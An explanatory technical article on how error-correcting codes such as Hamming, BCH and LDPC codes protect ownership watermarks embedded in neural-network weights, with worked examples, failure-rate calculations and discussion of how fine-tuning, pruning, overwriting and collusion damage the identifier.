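# Error-correcting codes in watermarks for neural networks

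## Watermarks in network weights and the basics of error correction

A watermark in a neural network is a hidden signal that the network's owner embeds to recognise copies later. It usually carries an identifier, a string of bits that stands for an owner's name, a serial number or a digital signature. Other people often retrain copies, shrink them or build products on them, and any of these changes can flip some of the identifier's bits. Engineers have long handled the same problem in computer memory and radio links with error-correcting codes, which turn a message into a longer string with enough redundancy to recover the original from a damaged version. The first paper on watermarks in network weights, published in 2017, already suggested using such a code.

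### How copies come about

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, describe two situations in which an owner needs to show where a network came from. The first is when a private network leaks. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model under the name Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by a partner firm's employee. The second is when someone reuses a public network without credit. In 2024 the team behind a model named Llama3-V released it without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model it derived from, and withdrew it after others noticed. Owners who sell or lend a network can also use watermarks to give each recipient's copy its own serial number and trace a leak to its source.

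Without a watermark, people have to infer a model's origin from incidental clues. In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a network with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer found out within hours, but only because, as VentureBeat reported, Cursor had left "kimi" in a model name that its software transmitted. Cursor had a commercial licence, so it had failed to disclose the model's origin but had not stolen it. Resemblance between weights is another clue, but a company can dispute it. In July 2025 an entity called HonestAGI reported an "extraordinary correlation" between a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's. Huawei's laboratory denied training its model on top of anyone else's, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*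 (2025).

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a network's output for each input. A large network has billions of them. Fine-tuning means training a finished network further, usually on new data for a new task, which changes its weights. A copy's drift is the difference between its weights and the watermarked weights it started from. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, usually the smallest ones, so that the network needs fewer resources to run. Quantization rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits to store.

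These operations may have nothing to do with the watermark, which has to survive routine modifications as well as deliberate attacks. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reported that the legal-software company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3 to reduce its costs. The changes can be large. Cursor told eWeek (*Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026) that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

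Someone who suspects a copy can extract the identifier from the network's weights, which is called white-box reading, or from its answers, which is called query-only reading here and black-box in most papers. Query-only reading typically involves sending secret inputs for which the owner has trained the network to give a prearranged response. *VertMark* (2026) argues for queries on practical grounds, because many suspect networks run behind a paid interface where a verifier never sees the weights. Composer 2 was one of these, so a white-box watermark in Kimi's weights would not have helped an outsider until someone obtained Cursor's weights, for instance by court order. When the copy circulates openly, a verifier can read its weights directly. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) argues that white-box reading is the better choice in that case, because several successive contributors can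 each keep their own identifier in the same network.

In distillation, a developer trains a new network on the outputs of an old one without copying its weights. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of doing this on a wide scale. A watermark that exists only in the old network's weights does not transfer to the new one, so no error-correcting code can recover it there.

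### The first weight watermark

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) writes an identifier into one layer of an image classifier. The layer consists of filters, small blocks of weights that the network slides across its input. Anyone can shuffle the filters and adjust the next layer to match without changing what the network computes. The scheme therefore uses the position-by-position average of the filters, which shuffling does not change. This average is a list of M numbers, w₁ to w_M. In the layer that the experiments used most, 36,864 weights were averaged into M = 576 numbers.

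The secret key is a matrix X with one row for each bit of the identifier and M columns. The owner fills it with random numbers from a standard normal distribution and never changes it afterwards. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each number in row j by the corresponding weight and adds up the products:

sⱼ = Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ

This sum is the projection of the weights onto row j. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. In a network without the watermark, the signs are random, so about half of the bits match any given identifier.

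To write the identifier, the owner has to get all the signs right. Training normally works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task, and Uchida and colleagues added a second term to it:

total loss = task loss + λ × embedding loss

embedding loss = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], with yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−sⱼ))

Here bⱼ is the bit the owner wants at position j, and yⱼ is the projection sⱼ squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. When bⱼ is 1, the loss falls as sⱼ becomes more positive; when bⱼ is 0, it falls as sⱼ becomes more negative. Training therefore pushes each projection to the correct side of zero and some distance from it. That distance is the bit's safety margin, because later drift must exceed it to flip the bit. λ sets how hard training pushes, and the main experiments used 0.01.

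Writing the watermark during training had almost no effect on accuracy. The classifier got 8.04% of its test images wrong without a watermark and 7.97% with a 256-bit one. Uchida and colleagues also tried moving the weights of the finished classifier towards the identifier, with a penalty on the distance moved but no regard for the task. A small change to the weights left 32.4% of the bits wrong and raised the test error to 8.52%. A change large enough to get every bit right raised it to 10.57%. They suggest that embedding during training works better because a large network has many settings of its weights that do the task about equally well, and the extra loss term only has to steer training towards one that also has the right signs.

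The random matrix matters too. Uchida and colleagues compared it with two alternatives, one that stored each bit in a single averaged weight and one that stored it in the difference between two. Both had slightly higher task error (8.21% and 8.37%) and visibly distorted the distribution of the weights, which could reveal the watermark to an attacker. With a random matrix, every bit depends on all 576 averaged weights, an early form of what later work treats as spread-spectrum embedding.

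The experiments always used a string of 256 ones as the identifier, but any other identifier would have been equally hard to write. Changing a 1 to a 0 is equivalent to reversing the signs in one row of X, and a row of normally distributed random numbers is just as likely as the same row with its signs reversed.

### What the identifier survived

Uchida and colleagues fine-tuned the watermarked classifier without the embedding loss and still read all 256 bits correctly. This held both when they trained further on the same pictures (CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes) and when the network had first learned a different set, Caltech-101, and then moved to CIFAR-10. In the second, harder case, the embedding loss rose from 0.006 to 0.016, so the projections had moved somewhat closer to zero, but none had crossed it.

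For pruning, they removed the smallest weights in the layer first. The watermark had no wrong bits with 65% of the weights removed, and two wrong bits out of 256 with 80% removed. Even heavy pruning did little harm because small weights contribute little to the projections. They remarked that an error-correcting code, such as a BCH code, could easily repair two wrong bits, but they did not build or test one.

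Overwriting did far more damage. When Uchida and colleagues wrote a second 256-bit identifier into the same layer with a different secret matrix, 30.9% of the first identifier's bits came out wrong. The error rate was 8.6% in a larger layer with 1,152 averaged weights and 0.4% in one with 2,304. An attacker who didn't know which layer held the identifier would have to overwrite them all.

These shares of wrong bits are called bit error rates, and they are "raw" before error correction. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the paper, reports the raw bit error rate right after embedding for identifiers of increasing length. The results below are for the layer with 576 averaged weights.

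| Identifier length (bits) | Raw bit error rate | Embedding loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.00 | 0.0005 | 7.97% |
| 512 | 0.00 | 0.0008 | 8.47% |
| 1,024 | 0.00 | 0.067 | 8.43% |
| 2,048 | 0.28 | 0.535 | 8.17% |

The two larger layers held even 2,048 bits without an error. Uchida and colleagues had advised keeping the identifier shorter than the number of averaged weights, but 1,024 bits fitted into 576 of them, and *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) lists this capacity as a merit of the random matrix. A geometric theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 explains where embedding starts to fail. M weights can almost certainly produce any pattern of signs if the pattern is clearly shorter than 2M, and almost certainly cannot if it is clearly longer. For 576 weights the limit is 1,152 bits, which falls between the last two rows of the table.

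However, a projection with the correct sign can still be close enough to zero to flip easily. The embedding loss at 1,024 bits was about 140 times the loss at 256, which means that many projections lay much closer to zero. Both papers ran their fine-tuning and pruning tests with only 256 bits, so the results don't show how the longer identifiers would have fared. The test errors do not rise steadily with length, and differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance variation between training runs.

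Nagai and colleagues also confirmed that the watermark does not survive distillation. They trained a new network on the watermarked network's predictions. Its test error was only 8.40%, but 54% of the watermark bits were wrong, about the rate expected by chance.

All of this concerned one classifier that is small by today's standards. Later work has kept the basic reading rule. *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020) built on Uchida's algorithm, and in June 2026 Zhang and colleagues still read each bit from the sign of a secret projection, now in large language models. They choose weights that matter to the network and tend to change little, and they write each bit with a deliberate margin. They report that both old and newly added identifiers remained readable with high accuracy through successive fine-tunings, each of which could change every weight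 in the model. The 2017 result on fine-tuning therefore extends beyond small image networks, though the newer scheme takes extra measures to achieve it.

### What an error-correcting code adds

Two wrong bits out of 256 may do no harm if the identifier is a name in plain text. If it is a digital signature, the owner must recover the exact string, because one wrong bit makes verification fail.

An error-correcting code is a list of permitted strings, its codewords, all of the same length n. To carry an identifier of k bits, the list needs 2ᵏ codewords, one for every possible identifier. The code rate is k/n, so a low rate means much redundancy. The minimum distance d is the smallest number of positions in which any two codewords differ. Suppose that drift flips e bits of a codeword and the reader picks the codeword nearest to the damaged string. The right one is e positions away, and every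 other one is at least d − e away. The reader is therefore certain to choose correctly as long as e is no larger than

t = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. This t is the correction radius.

A code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 is small enough to work by hand. It has n = 7, k = 4 and d = 3, so t = 1. The four identifier bits go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit takes whatever value makes the number of ones in its group even:

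- check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The identifier 1011 fills positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of the codeword. Positions 3, 5 and 7 hold two ones, an even number, so check bit 1 is 0. Positions 3, 6 and 7 hold three ones, so check bit 2 is 1 to make the total even. Positions 5, 6 and 7 hold two ones, so check bit 4 is 0. The codeword is 0110011.

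Suppose that fine-tuning flips the bit at position 6, so the reader extracts 0110001. The first group still has an even number of ones, but the groups of check bits 2 and 4 do not. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the wrong bit. The reader flips it back and takes 1011 from positions 3, 5, 6 and 7.

The method cannot correct two flips, and it gives no sign that it has failed. If positions 6 and 7 both flip, the reader extracts 0110000. Only the first check fails, so the reader flips position 1 and gets 1110000, a valid codeword for the wrong identifier, 1000.

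A code can repair more damage when the reader knows which bits are missing. A bit is erased when its position is known but its value is lost. If positions 6 and 7 are erased, the string reads 01100??. The first group contains a single one among its known positions, so position 7 must be 1. The second group then requires position 6 to be 1 as well. The code has recovered two erasures, although it cannot repair two flips. In general, a code can fill in up to d − 1 erasures, about twice as many as the flips it can repair. A weight watermark mostly suffers flips, because reading a sign always returns 0 or 1, with no indication when the value is wrong. A bit counts as erased only when separate evidence shows that it is lost, for instance when pruning has set every weight that carried it to zero.

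Encryption and checksums also turn one string of bits into another, but neither corrects errors. Encryption hides a message from anyone without the key, and with many ciphers a single flipped bit garbles a whole block of the decrypted text. An error-correcting code does not hide the message. Its rules can be public, and the secrecy of a watermark like Uchida's depends on the matrix X. A checksum is a short string computed from the message that shows whether something has changed but not which bit, so the reader can reject a damaged identifier but cannot restore it. Designers can combine all three, and a checksum inside the identifier would catch most wrong repairs of the kind just shown.

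How much redundancy a watermark needs depends heavily on the damage. Uchida and colleagues were right that two errors are easy to correct. A BCH code of length 255 that corrects any two wrong bits uses 16 positions for checks and leaves 239 for the identifier. The overwriting result, an error rate of 30.9% in 256 bits, means 79 wrong bits, which is too many for a useful code. By the Plotkin bound, a classical limit on codes, a code of length 256 that corrects any 79 errors has at most four codewords, enough for a two-bit identifier. Correcting more errors also raises the risk of a false match, in which the reader finds an identifier in a network that does not derive from the owner's.

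Redundancy also takes up room in the weights. At a code rate of 1/4, a 256-bit identifier becomes a 1,024-bit codeword. Nagai and colleagues found the embedding loss 140 times higher at that length in the 576-weight layer. Less drift would then be enough to flip a bit. The owner can use a larger λ to push the projections further from zero, at some risk to the network's accuracy, or can choose a shorter identifier or accept that the identifier will survive less change. A larger layer eases this tradeoff but does not remove it. Error correction helps only if the code repairs more errors than the longer codeword adds.

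## How a damaged identifier is recovered in full

An owner has to choose a code before anyone alters the copy, so the choice depends on a model of the damage, which coding theorists call a channel. The simplest channel flips each bit of the codeword independently with the same probability p. It describes all the damage that fine-tuning, pruning or quantization does to the watermark with one number, the raw bit error rate p. How far the weights must drift to reach a given p depends on how many of them carry each bit.

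### The failure formula and its threshold

A standard decoder searches for a codeword within t positions of the string it reads, so it recovers the identifier whenever at most t of the n bits have flipped. The probability that one particular set of i positions flips and the rest do not is pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, and there are C(n,i) ways to choose the set. Adding up every case with more than t flips gives

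P(failure) = Σ_{i>t} C(n,i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, use this formula for a code that protects stored weights against memory faults. They add a simpler bound that holds for any p below t/n:

P(failure) ≤ exp(−2n(t/n − p)²)

The bound is a special case of an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let X be the number of flips and s any positive number. If X exceeds t, then e^(sX) exceeds e^(st), which happens with probability at most the average of e^(sX) divided by e^(st). Hoeffding showed that this average is at most exp(snp + ns²/8). Dividing by e^(st) gives exp(ns²/8 − s(t − np)), which is smallest at s = 4(t − np)/n, and substituting this value gives the bound. For p above t/n, the same argument with −X in place of X shows that the probability of success is at most exp(−2n(p − t/n)²).

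Both exponents grow with n, so the change from success to failure at p = t/n is more abrupt for longer codewords. For example, a code of length 1,270 that corrects 100 errors has t/n = 7.9%. At p = 5% it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, and at p = 10% it succeeds less than once in 100.

Rahaman and colleagues measured a drop of this kind in an image classifier, ResNet-50. With a code that corrects four errors per codeword, the classifier's accuracy was 81.5% when 1% of the exposed bits flipped, 64.3% at 3% and 2.6% at 6%. With a code that corrects twelve errors, accuracy was still 77.3% when 12% of the bits flipped. That error rate exceeds the second code's t/n of 9.4%, but the experiment damaged only the data bits and left the check bits intact. In a watermark, the check bits can be damaged too, because they are stored in the same weights as the data bits.

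When an identifier has more errors than the code can correct, the decoder may report failure or return a wrong identifier. Codes with little redundancy often return a wrong one. In a hardware version that corrects two errors, Rahaman and colleagues found that 44% to 47% of blocks with too many errors were decoded incorrectly without any warning. Stronger codes leave more space between codewords. For the code in the next example, only about 1 in 40,000 random strings is close enough to a codeword to be decoded.

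### A 128-bit identifier at a 3% error rate

Without a code, a 128-bit identifier survives only if every bit does. At p = 3% the probability is 0.97¹²⁸, or 2.0%.

BCH codes, named after Bose, Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem, let the designer fix t in advance. At length 2ᵐ − 1, each corrected error requires at most m check bits. Han's *BCH Codes* lists one with n = 127 and k = 64, written BCH(127,64), that corrects ten errors. Two such blocks hold the 128 bits in 254 positions. On average 3.8 bits flip in each block, and the formula puts the probability of more than ten at 0.16%. Both blocks therefore decode with probability 0.9984², or 99.7%. Hoeffding's bound explains the threshold, but it is far too loose for choosing a short code, since it only limits the probability that one block fails to at most 55%.

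| Raw bit error rate p | Uncoded identifier intact | One block recovered | Both blocks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.6% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |
| 3% | 2.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 0.14% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| 8% | 0.002% | 56.2% | 31.6% |
| 10% | 0.0001% | 26.5% | 7.0% |
| 12% | under 0.0001% | 9.3% | 0.9% |

At this length the collapse is more of a slope than a cliff. Recovery is already unreliable at 5%, well before t/n = 7.9%.

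At a 3% flip rate, a single longer block fails less often than two short ones. BCH(255,131), which is in Han's table, is one position longer than the two short blocks together and fails about 0.03% of the time, against 0.32% for the pair. It corrects 18 errors, two fewer than the pair's total, but it can correct them wherever they fall, whereas a short block with eleven flips fails even if the other has none. This advantage is limited because, at a code rate of about one half, the share of positions a BCH code can correct falls as the code gets longer, from 7.9% at length 127 to 7.1% at 255 and 5.9% at 511.

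Codes labelled BCH(127,64) can also differ in how many errors they are guaranteed to correct. *On Hard and Soft Decision Decoding of BCH Codes* (2021) compares several codes of that size, including one with a minimum distance of 15 instead of 21. That code guarantees only seven corrections and would recover the identifier 92.5% of the time at p = 3%.

### Whether the flips are independent

All of these figures assume independent flips, but fine-tuning does not look like independent noise. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) split the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into separate directions, which are patterns of change across the whole matrix. In a small language model, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the change's energy (the sum of its squares), compared with 0.6% for random numbers. Most of the rest was spread across many weak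 directions. *Memorization* (2025) reports that when a Llama language model learned the text of books, most weights barely moved and the large changes clustered in the earliest layers.

How much this matters depends on the layout of the watermark. In Uchida's scheme, each bit is read by projecting all the averaged weights onto its own random row of the key. Because the rows are drawn independently, any fixed drift in the weights, however lopsided, shifts each projection independently of the others. This holds provided the drift does not depend on the key, which should be nearly true of ordinary fine-tuning by someone who doesn't have it.

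The protection disappears if the owner writes each bit into its own small group of weights, because neighbouring bits can then fail together. Suppose the two BCH(127,64) blocks sit in different layers, and fine-tuning flips 6% of the bits in one and none in the other. The overall rate is still 3%, but the identifier is lost 14% of the time instead of 0.3%. The owner can prevent this by interleaving, which scatters the bits of each codeword over all the available positions with a secret permutation. Both blocks then receive a similar share of the damage, and the failure rate returns to about 0.3%.

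Rahaman and colleagues tested keyed scattering on memory faults, using 500 bit flips that an attack algorithm had picked to do the most damage to an image classifier. When each codeword covered adjacent weights, 22 codewords received more than the four errors they could correct, including one with 14, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 10.1%. With a keyed permutation and the same flips, no codeword had more than three errors, and accuracy was 94.9%. They also proved that if an attacker who does not know the permutation flips F bits across M codewords, the average number of errors in the worst-hit codeword grows no faster than F/M + log M/log log M.

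Scattering cannot help with differences in error rate between copies. If half of all copies have an error rate of 1% and the other half 5%, the average is 3%, but the two-block identifier fails in about 5% of copies. An owner should therefore choose a code for the heaviest change the identifier needs to survive, because the average error rate is a poor predictor of how often the identifier will fail.

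### Flips chosen by an adversary

Someone who can choose which bits to flip can destroy the two-block identifier with far fewer flips than random damage usually takes. Eleven flips are enough if they are all in one block, but eleven random flips among the 254 positions all land in the same block less than one time in a thousand.

Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, trace the two ways of thinking about errors to the founders of the field. Claude Shannon treated noise as random with known probabilities, while Hamming asked what a code could guarantee against the worst pattern of a given size. The difference is large. With random flips, very long codes can work at any rate below

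1 − H(p), with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which stays above zero until p reaches one half. Against an adversary who can flip a quarter of the positions or more, the achievable rate tends to zero as codewords get longer.

The two-bit limit for Uchida's overwriting test assumed a code that corrects every possible pattern of 79 errors. If the flips are random, the formula gives a maximum rate of 0.11, or about 28 bits in 256 positions. A real code of that length would carry fewer bits, but it could still hold a short serial number.

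A shared secret lets the owner achieve the random-flip rate even when an adversary chooses which bits to flip. *On Locally Decodable Codes in Resource Bounded Channels* (2019) describes a method that Richard Lipton proposed in 1994. The sender encodes the message, shuffles the codeword with a secret permutation and then inverts the bits at a secret random set of positions. The receiver undoes the inversions and then the shuffle, and decodes the result. The inversions make every string equally likely, so the adversary can't learn anything about the shuffle from the string. The errors therefore land at random positions in the original codeword, whichever bits the adversary flips.

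Both ends of a radio link must share the secret key, but a watermark's owner both writes and reads it, so the owner doesn't need to share the key with anyone. The random signs in a matrix like Uchida's already serve the same purpose as the inversions. But scrambling only randomises where the errors fall. An attacker can still prevent recovery by pushing the overall error rate past the threshold, and one who obtains the key may also succeed. Rahaman and colleagues found that an attacker with the key could overload codewords again, although each flip did less damage than before.

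### Using the confidence of each bit

The decoder described so far uses hard decoding, which keeps only the sign of each projection. Soft decoding also uses the size, because a projection barely below zero could easily have started above it, while one far below zero probably did not. If the owner wrote every bit at a distance A from zero and drift added normally distributed noise with variance σ², the log-odds that bit j is a 1 are 2Asⱼ/σ², where sⱼ is the projection for that bit. The best guess is then the codeword with the highest score Σⱼ cⱼsⱼ, where cⱼ is +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0.

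Soft decoding can recover the Hamming codeword 0110011 after the bit flips at positions 6 and 7 that defeated the hard decoder earlier. Suppose the seven projections are −0.9, 1.1, 0.8, −1.0, −1.2, −0.1 and −0.2. Their signs give 0110000, which the hard decoder wrongly corrects to 1110000. That codeword scores 3.5, while the correct one scores 4.7, the highest of all sixteen, because it differs in sign from only the two weakest projections.

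BCH(127,64) has 2⁶⁴ codewords, which makes scoring every one impossible, so practical decoders score a short list. In ordered statistics decoding, which *Short Block-length Codes for Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Communications* (2018) describes, the decoder sorts the bits by confidence, rebuilds candidate codewords from the k most reliable bits, and keeps the candidate closest to the actual readings. Chase decoding flips different combinations of the least reliable bits, runs a hard decoder on each version, and keeps the best result. *An Ordered-Reliability-Bits Chase Decoding Algorithm for BCH Codes* (2026) reduces the work by ordering the trials better and adding a rule for stopping early.

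*ECGGuard* (2026), a watermark for heart recordings, protects 16 bits with four 8-bit codewords. Hard decoding lost 2.0% of messages, but the loss fell to 0.05% when the decoder used bit probabilities and a fixed reordering compensated for less reliable positions. Both steps together produced this improvement, and there is no reason to expect the same factor from network weights. Some soft decoders also need to know how noisy the readings are. *TATTOOED* (2022), a network watermark, embeds 200 known bits alongside the identifier to estimate this noise.

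### A test on a language model

Average bit accuracy after decoding may not show how often the whole identifier is recovered. *HMARK* (2025), whose watermark is in images instead of weights, reports that BCH codes raised bit accuracy above 90% after an image generator was fine-tuned. If a failed decoding leaves about half of the bits wrong, 90% accuracy means that about one identifier in five was not recovered.

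Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report full recovery from the weights of a language model. They wanted a stolen copy to show when and where the theft took place, so the identifier was a 128-bit record of the time and origin. In January 2026 they described the following procedure:

1. Add zeros to the 128 bits to make 447, and encode them with BCH(511,447). Add more zeros to the codeword to reach 640 bits.
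2. Choose R weights at random in a single matrix of the model, and give each of the 640 bits its own random sequence of +1 and −1 over those weights.
3. Multiply each sequence by +1 or −1 according to its bit, add them all up and scale the sum by γ = 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the matrix's weights.
4. Remove one component from this sum, as explained below, and add the rest to the weights.

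Reading a bit means multiplying the R weights by the bit's sequence, adding up the products and taking the sign of the sum. The original weights add random noise to that sum with a standard deviation of about σ√R, and the watermark adds γR = 6σ√R. Before any damage, the watermark's contribution to each bit is therefore six standard deviations of the noise.

The component they removed lies along a gradient g, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. Brown and colleagues computed it from 2,048 tokens (word fragments) of general text and replaced the watermark Δw with

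Δw − (g·Δw/‖g‖²)g

This makes the watermark perpendicular to g, so that, to a first approximation, the watermark and training on such text do not disturb each other. The step may have contributed little, since one direction among R is a tiny part of a random watermark, and they report no comparison without it. Computing the watermark took a tenth of a second on one A100 graphics processor.

They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens of instructions and answers, at learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. The raw bit error rate stayed below 3%, and they report that the decoder therefore recovered the whole identifier without error.

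The conclusion does not follow. BCH(511,447) has 64 check bits, and a code of this length needs nine for each error it corrects, so it can correct seven errors. Han's table has no entry for 447 identifier bits, but the code with 448 corrects seven errors and the one with 439 corrects eight. An error rate of 3% in 511 bits means about 15 errors, and by the failure formula the decoder would then succeed only 1.4% of the time. For a 99% chance of success, the error rate would have to be below about 0.6%, or about three wrong bits.

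Two explanations could reconcile the result with the code. The error rate was reported only as "below 3%" and may have been much lower. Alternatively, the reader may have used the padding. Of the 447 bits that went into the code, 319 were zeros that the owner knew in advance. Resetting those positions to zero before decoding effectively shortens the code to 192 positions, with about six errors at a rate of 3%. Seven corrections would then be enough 78% of the time at 3% and 96% at 2%. The published procedure doesn't include this step.

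The question would not have mattered with a different code. Brown and colleagues filled most of their codeword with zeros that carry no information. For the same 511 positions, Han lists a BCH code that carries 130 bits and corrects 55 errors, which would recover the identifier about 99% of the time even at a raw error rate of 8%.

The result is still useful evidence that a spread watermark in a language model can remain readable after ordinary fine-tuning, but the test was mild. Altaf fine-tuned much smaller models for three passes of about 1.75 million tokens each, far less training than Cursor gave Composer 2. Brown and colleagues also watermarked only one matrix, assuming others would behave similarly, and did not test deliberate attempts to remove the identifier.

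## Spreading each coded bit over many weights

A code can recover the identifier only if the raw bit error rate stays below the code's threshold, so the owner also needs to keep that rate low. The usual method, spread-spectrum transmission, comes from radio. The sender spreads a weak signal over a wide band of frequencies in a secret pattern, and a receiver who knows the pattern adds the pieces back together. Armies valued the method because the signal is hard to detect or jam, and third-generation mobile networks used it to let many phones share one frequency. *TATTOOED*, a 2022 paper by Giulio Pagnotta and four colleagues, applied it to network weights and appeared at a peer-reviewed security conference in December 2024.

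### How TATTOOED writes and reads a bit

The owner selects R weights in a trained network and gives each of the P bits its own spreading sequence, a secret random string of R signs, each +1 or −1. Marking the network is a single addition:

W′ = W + γCb

Here W is the list of selected weights, b is the list of bits written as +1 and −1, and C is a table whose columns c₁ to c_P are the spreading sequences. The embedding strength γ sets the small amount by which each bit moves every selected weight.

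To read bit i from a copy, the owner subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights, multiplies each difference by the matching sign in cᵢ, and adds up the products:

yᵢ = cᵢ·(W_copy − W)

As in Uchida's scheme, the sign of the sum gives the bit.

Suppose that two bits share eight weights, with γ = 0.01 and these sequences:

- c₁ = + + − + − − + −
- c₂ = + − + + − + − −

To store a 1 and a 0, the owner adds 0.01 × (c₁ − c₂), which changes the eight weights by 0, 0.02, −0.02, 0, 0, −0.02, 0.02 and 0. The first reading is then 0.08 and the second is −0.08. If fine-tuning later moves the third weight by 0.05, which is more than the watermark changed any weight, the readings become 0.03 and −0.03, and both bits still read correctly.

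Reading the watermark this way requires the original weights, because otherwise the result would include cᵢ·W, which acts as noise. Uchida and colleagues avoided this problem by training the projections to have the right signs, and Brown and colleagues by making the watermark strong enough to stand out from the original weights. The owner of a TATTOOED watermark can regenerate the sequences from a 512-bit key but has to store all the selected weights as they were before marking. Anyone who obtains those stored weights can restore the unmarked weights exactly. Subtracting the original weights also works only if the suspect model's weights are still in their original order, which an attacker can change.

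Marking a network requires no training. Pagnotta and colleagues marked a network of 198,656 weights in 11 seconds and read the watermark in 2 seconds. The time grows in proportion to the number of weights, so at that speed a billion weights would take about 15 hours to mark. The owner of a large language model would therefore use faster hardware or mark only a small part of the model.

### How much drift it takes to flip a bit

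Let δ be the copy's drift in the selected weights. The reading for bit i then has three parts:

yᵢ = bᵢγR + γΣ_{j≠i} bⱼ(cᵢ·cⱼ) + cᵢ·δ

The part bᵢγR is the signal. All R weights contribute to it with the same sign, so it grows in proportion to R.

The middle part is interference from the other P − 1 bits. Each product cᵢ·cⱼ is a sum of R random signs, with mean zero and variance R. Together, the other bits contribute a variance of γ²R(P − 1).

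The last part is the effect of the drift. If the drift does not depend on the secret sequences, cᵢ·δ adds up the R changes with random signs, so its mean is zero and its variance is ‖δ‖², the sum of the squared changes.

With many weights, the sum of the two noise terms is close to a normal distribution. The bit flips when the noise exceeds the signal in the wrong direction, so

p ≈ Q(γR / √(γ²R(P − 1) + ‖δ‖²))

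where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

For example, in the network of 198,656 weights, with P = 504 and γ = 0.0005, the watermark changes a typical weight by γ√P, or 0.011. The signal is γR = 99.3, and interference adds noise with a standard deviation of 5.0, so without drift the signal is about 20 standard deviations from zero.

| Typical drift per weight | Drift length ÷ watermark length | Raw bit error rate |
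|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.0007% |
| 0.10 | 8.9 | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 13.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.20 | 17.8 | 13.3% |
| 0.30 | 26.7 | 22.9% |

Drift as large as the watermark itself does nothing noticeable. To flip 13% of the bits, it has to be about 18 times as large. The watermark's length is γ√(RP), and writing r for the ratio in the middle column turns the formula into

p ≈ Q(√(R / (P(1 + r²))))

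The strength γ cancels out, so for a given ratio of drift to watermark, only the number of weights per bit matters. The tolerable ratio grows with the square root of that number. With a hundred times as many weights and the same identifier, the drift in the last rows would have to be ten times larger relative to the watermark to have the same effect.

### Drift that is not random

Undirected drift does little damage because almost none of it points along any one sequence. In the example, a drift of length 89 leaves 87% of the bits correct. But someone who knows one sequence can flip its bit with a drift of length γ√R, about 0.22. With all the sequences and bits, they can erase the whole watermark by subtracting γCb, a drift of length 5.

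An attacker may not need the key for this. Suppose an owner gives two customers copies with different serial numbers, written with the same sequences. If the customers average their weights, the signal cancels wherever the two codewords differ, typically in about half the positions. The experiments in *TATTOOED* do not cover this attack.

Ordinary training can also weaken the watermark. Weight decay, a common setting, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which shrinks the watermark too. Fine-tuning may undo part of the watermark if the added noise made the network worse at its task. If training removes a share a of the watermark, the signal falls from γR to (1 − a)γR, regardless of the random part of the drift.

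This effect can be large. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, which are typical for image classifiers, plain gradient descent takes about 14,000 steps to halve any part of the weights that training on the task does not maintain. That is about 60 passes through a dataset of 30,000 training images in batches of 128.

### How the LDPC decoder uses the noise estimate

Pagnotta and colleagues encode the identifier with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code. Robert Gallager invented these codes in 1960, and Wi-Fi and 5G now use them. Like the Hamming code, an LDPC code requires certain groups of positions to each contain an even number of ones. "Low-density" means that each group is small even when the codeword is long. At their code rate of 1/2, with every position in three groups, a group covers six positions on average. Their shorter identifier, the text "TATTOOED watermark!",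 has 152 bits and becomes a codeword of 304 bits.

This is a soft decoder, and it estimates the noise from a preamble of 200 known random bits that the owner embeds before the codeword. The reader proceeds as follows:

1. Multiply each of the 200 preamble readings by its known sign, so that all of them should be positive. Their average is the gain, an estimate of the signal that remains.
2. Divide every reading by the gain. An undamaged bit now reads close to +1 or −1, and the spread of the preamble readings around +1 gives the standard deviation of the noise, σ.
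3. Turn each codeword reading r into log-odds L = 2r/σ², which are positive if the bit is probably a 1.
4. Let each group estimate each of its bits from the other five, add these estimates to the bit's own log-odds, and repeat until every group has an even number of ones or the decoder gives up.

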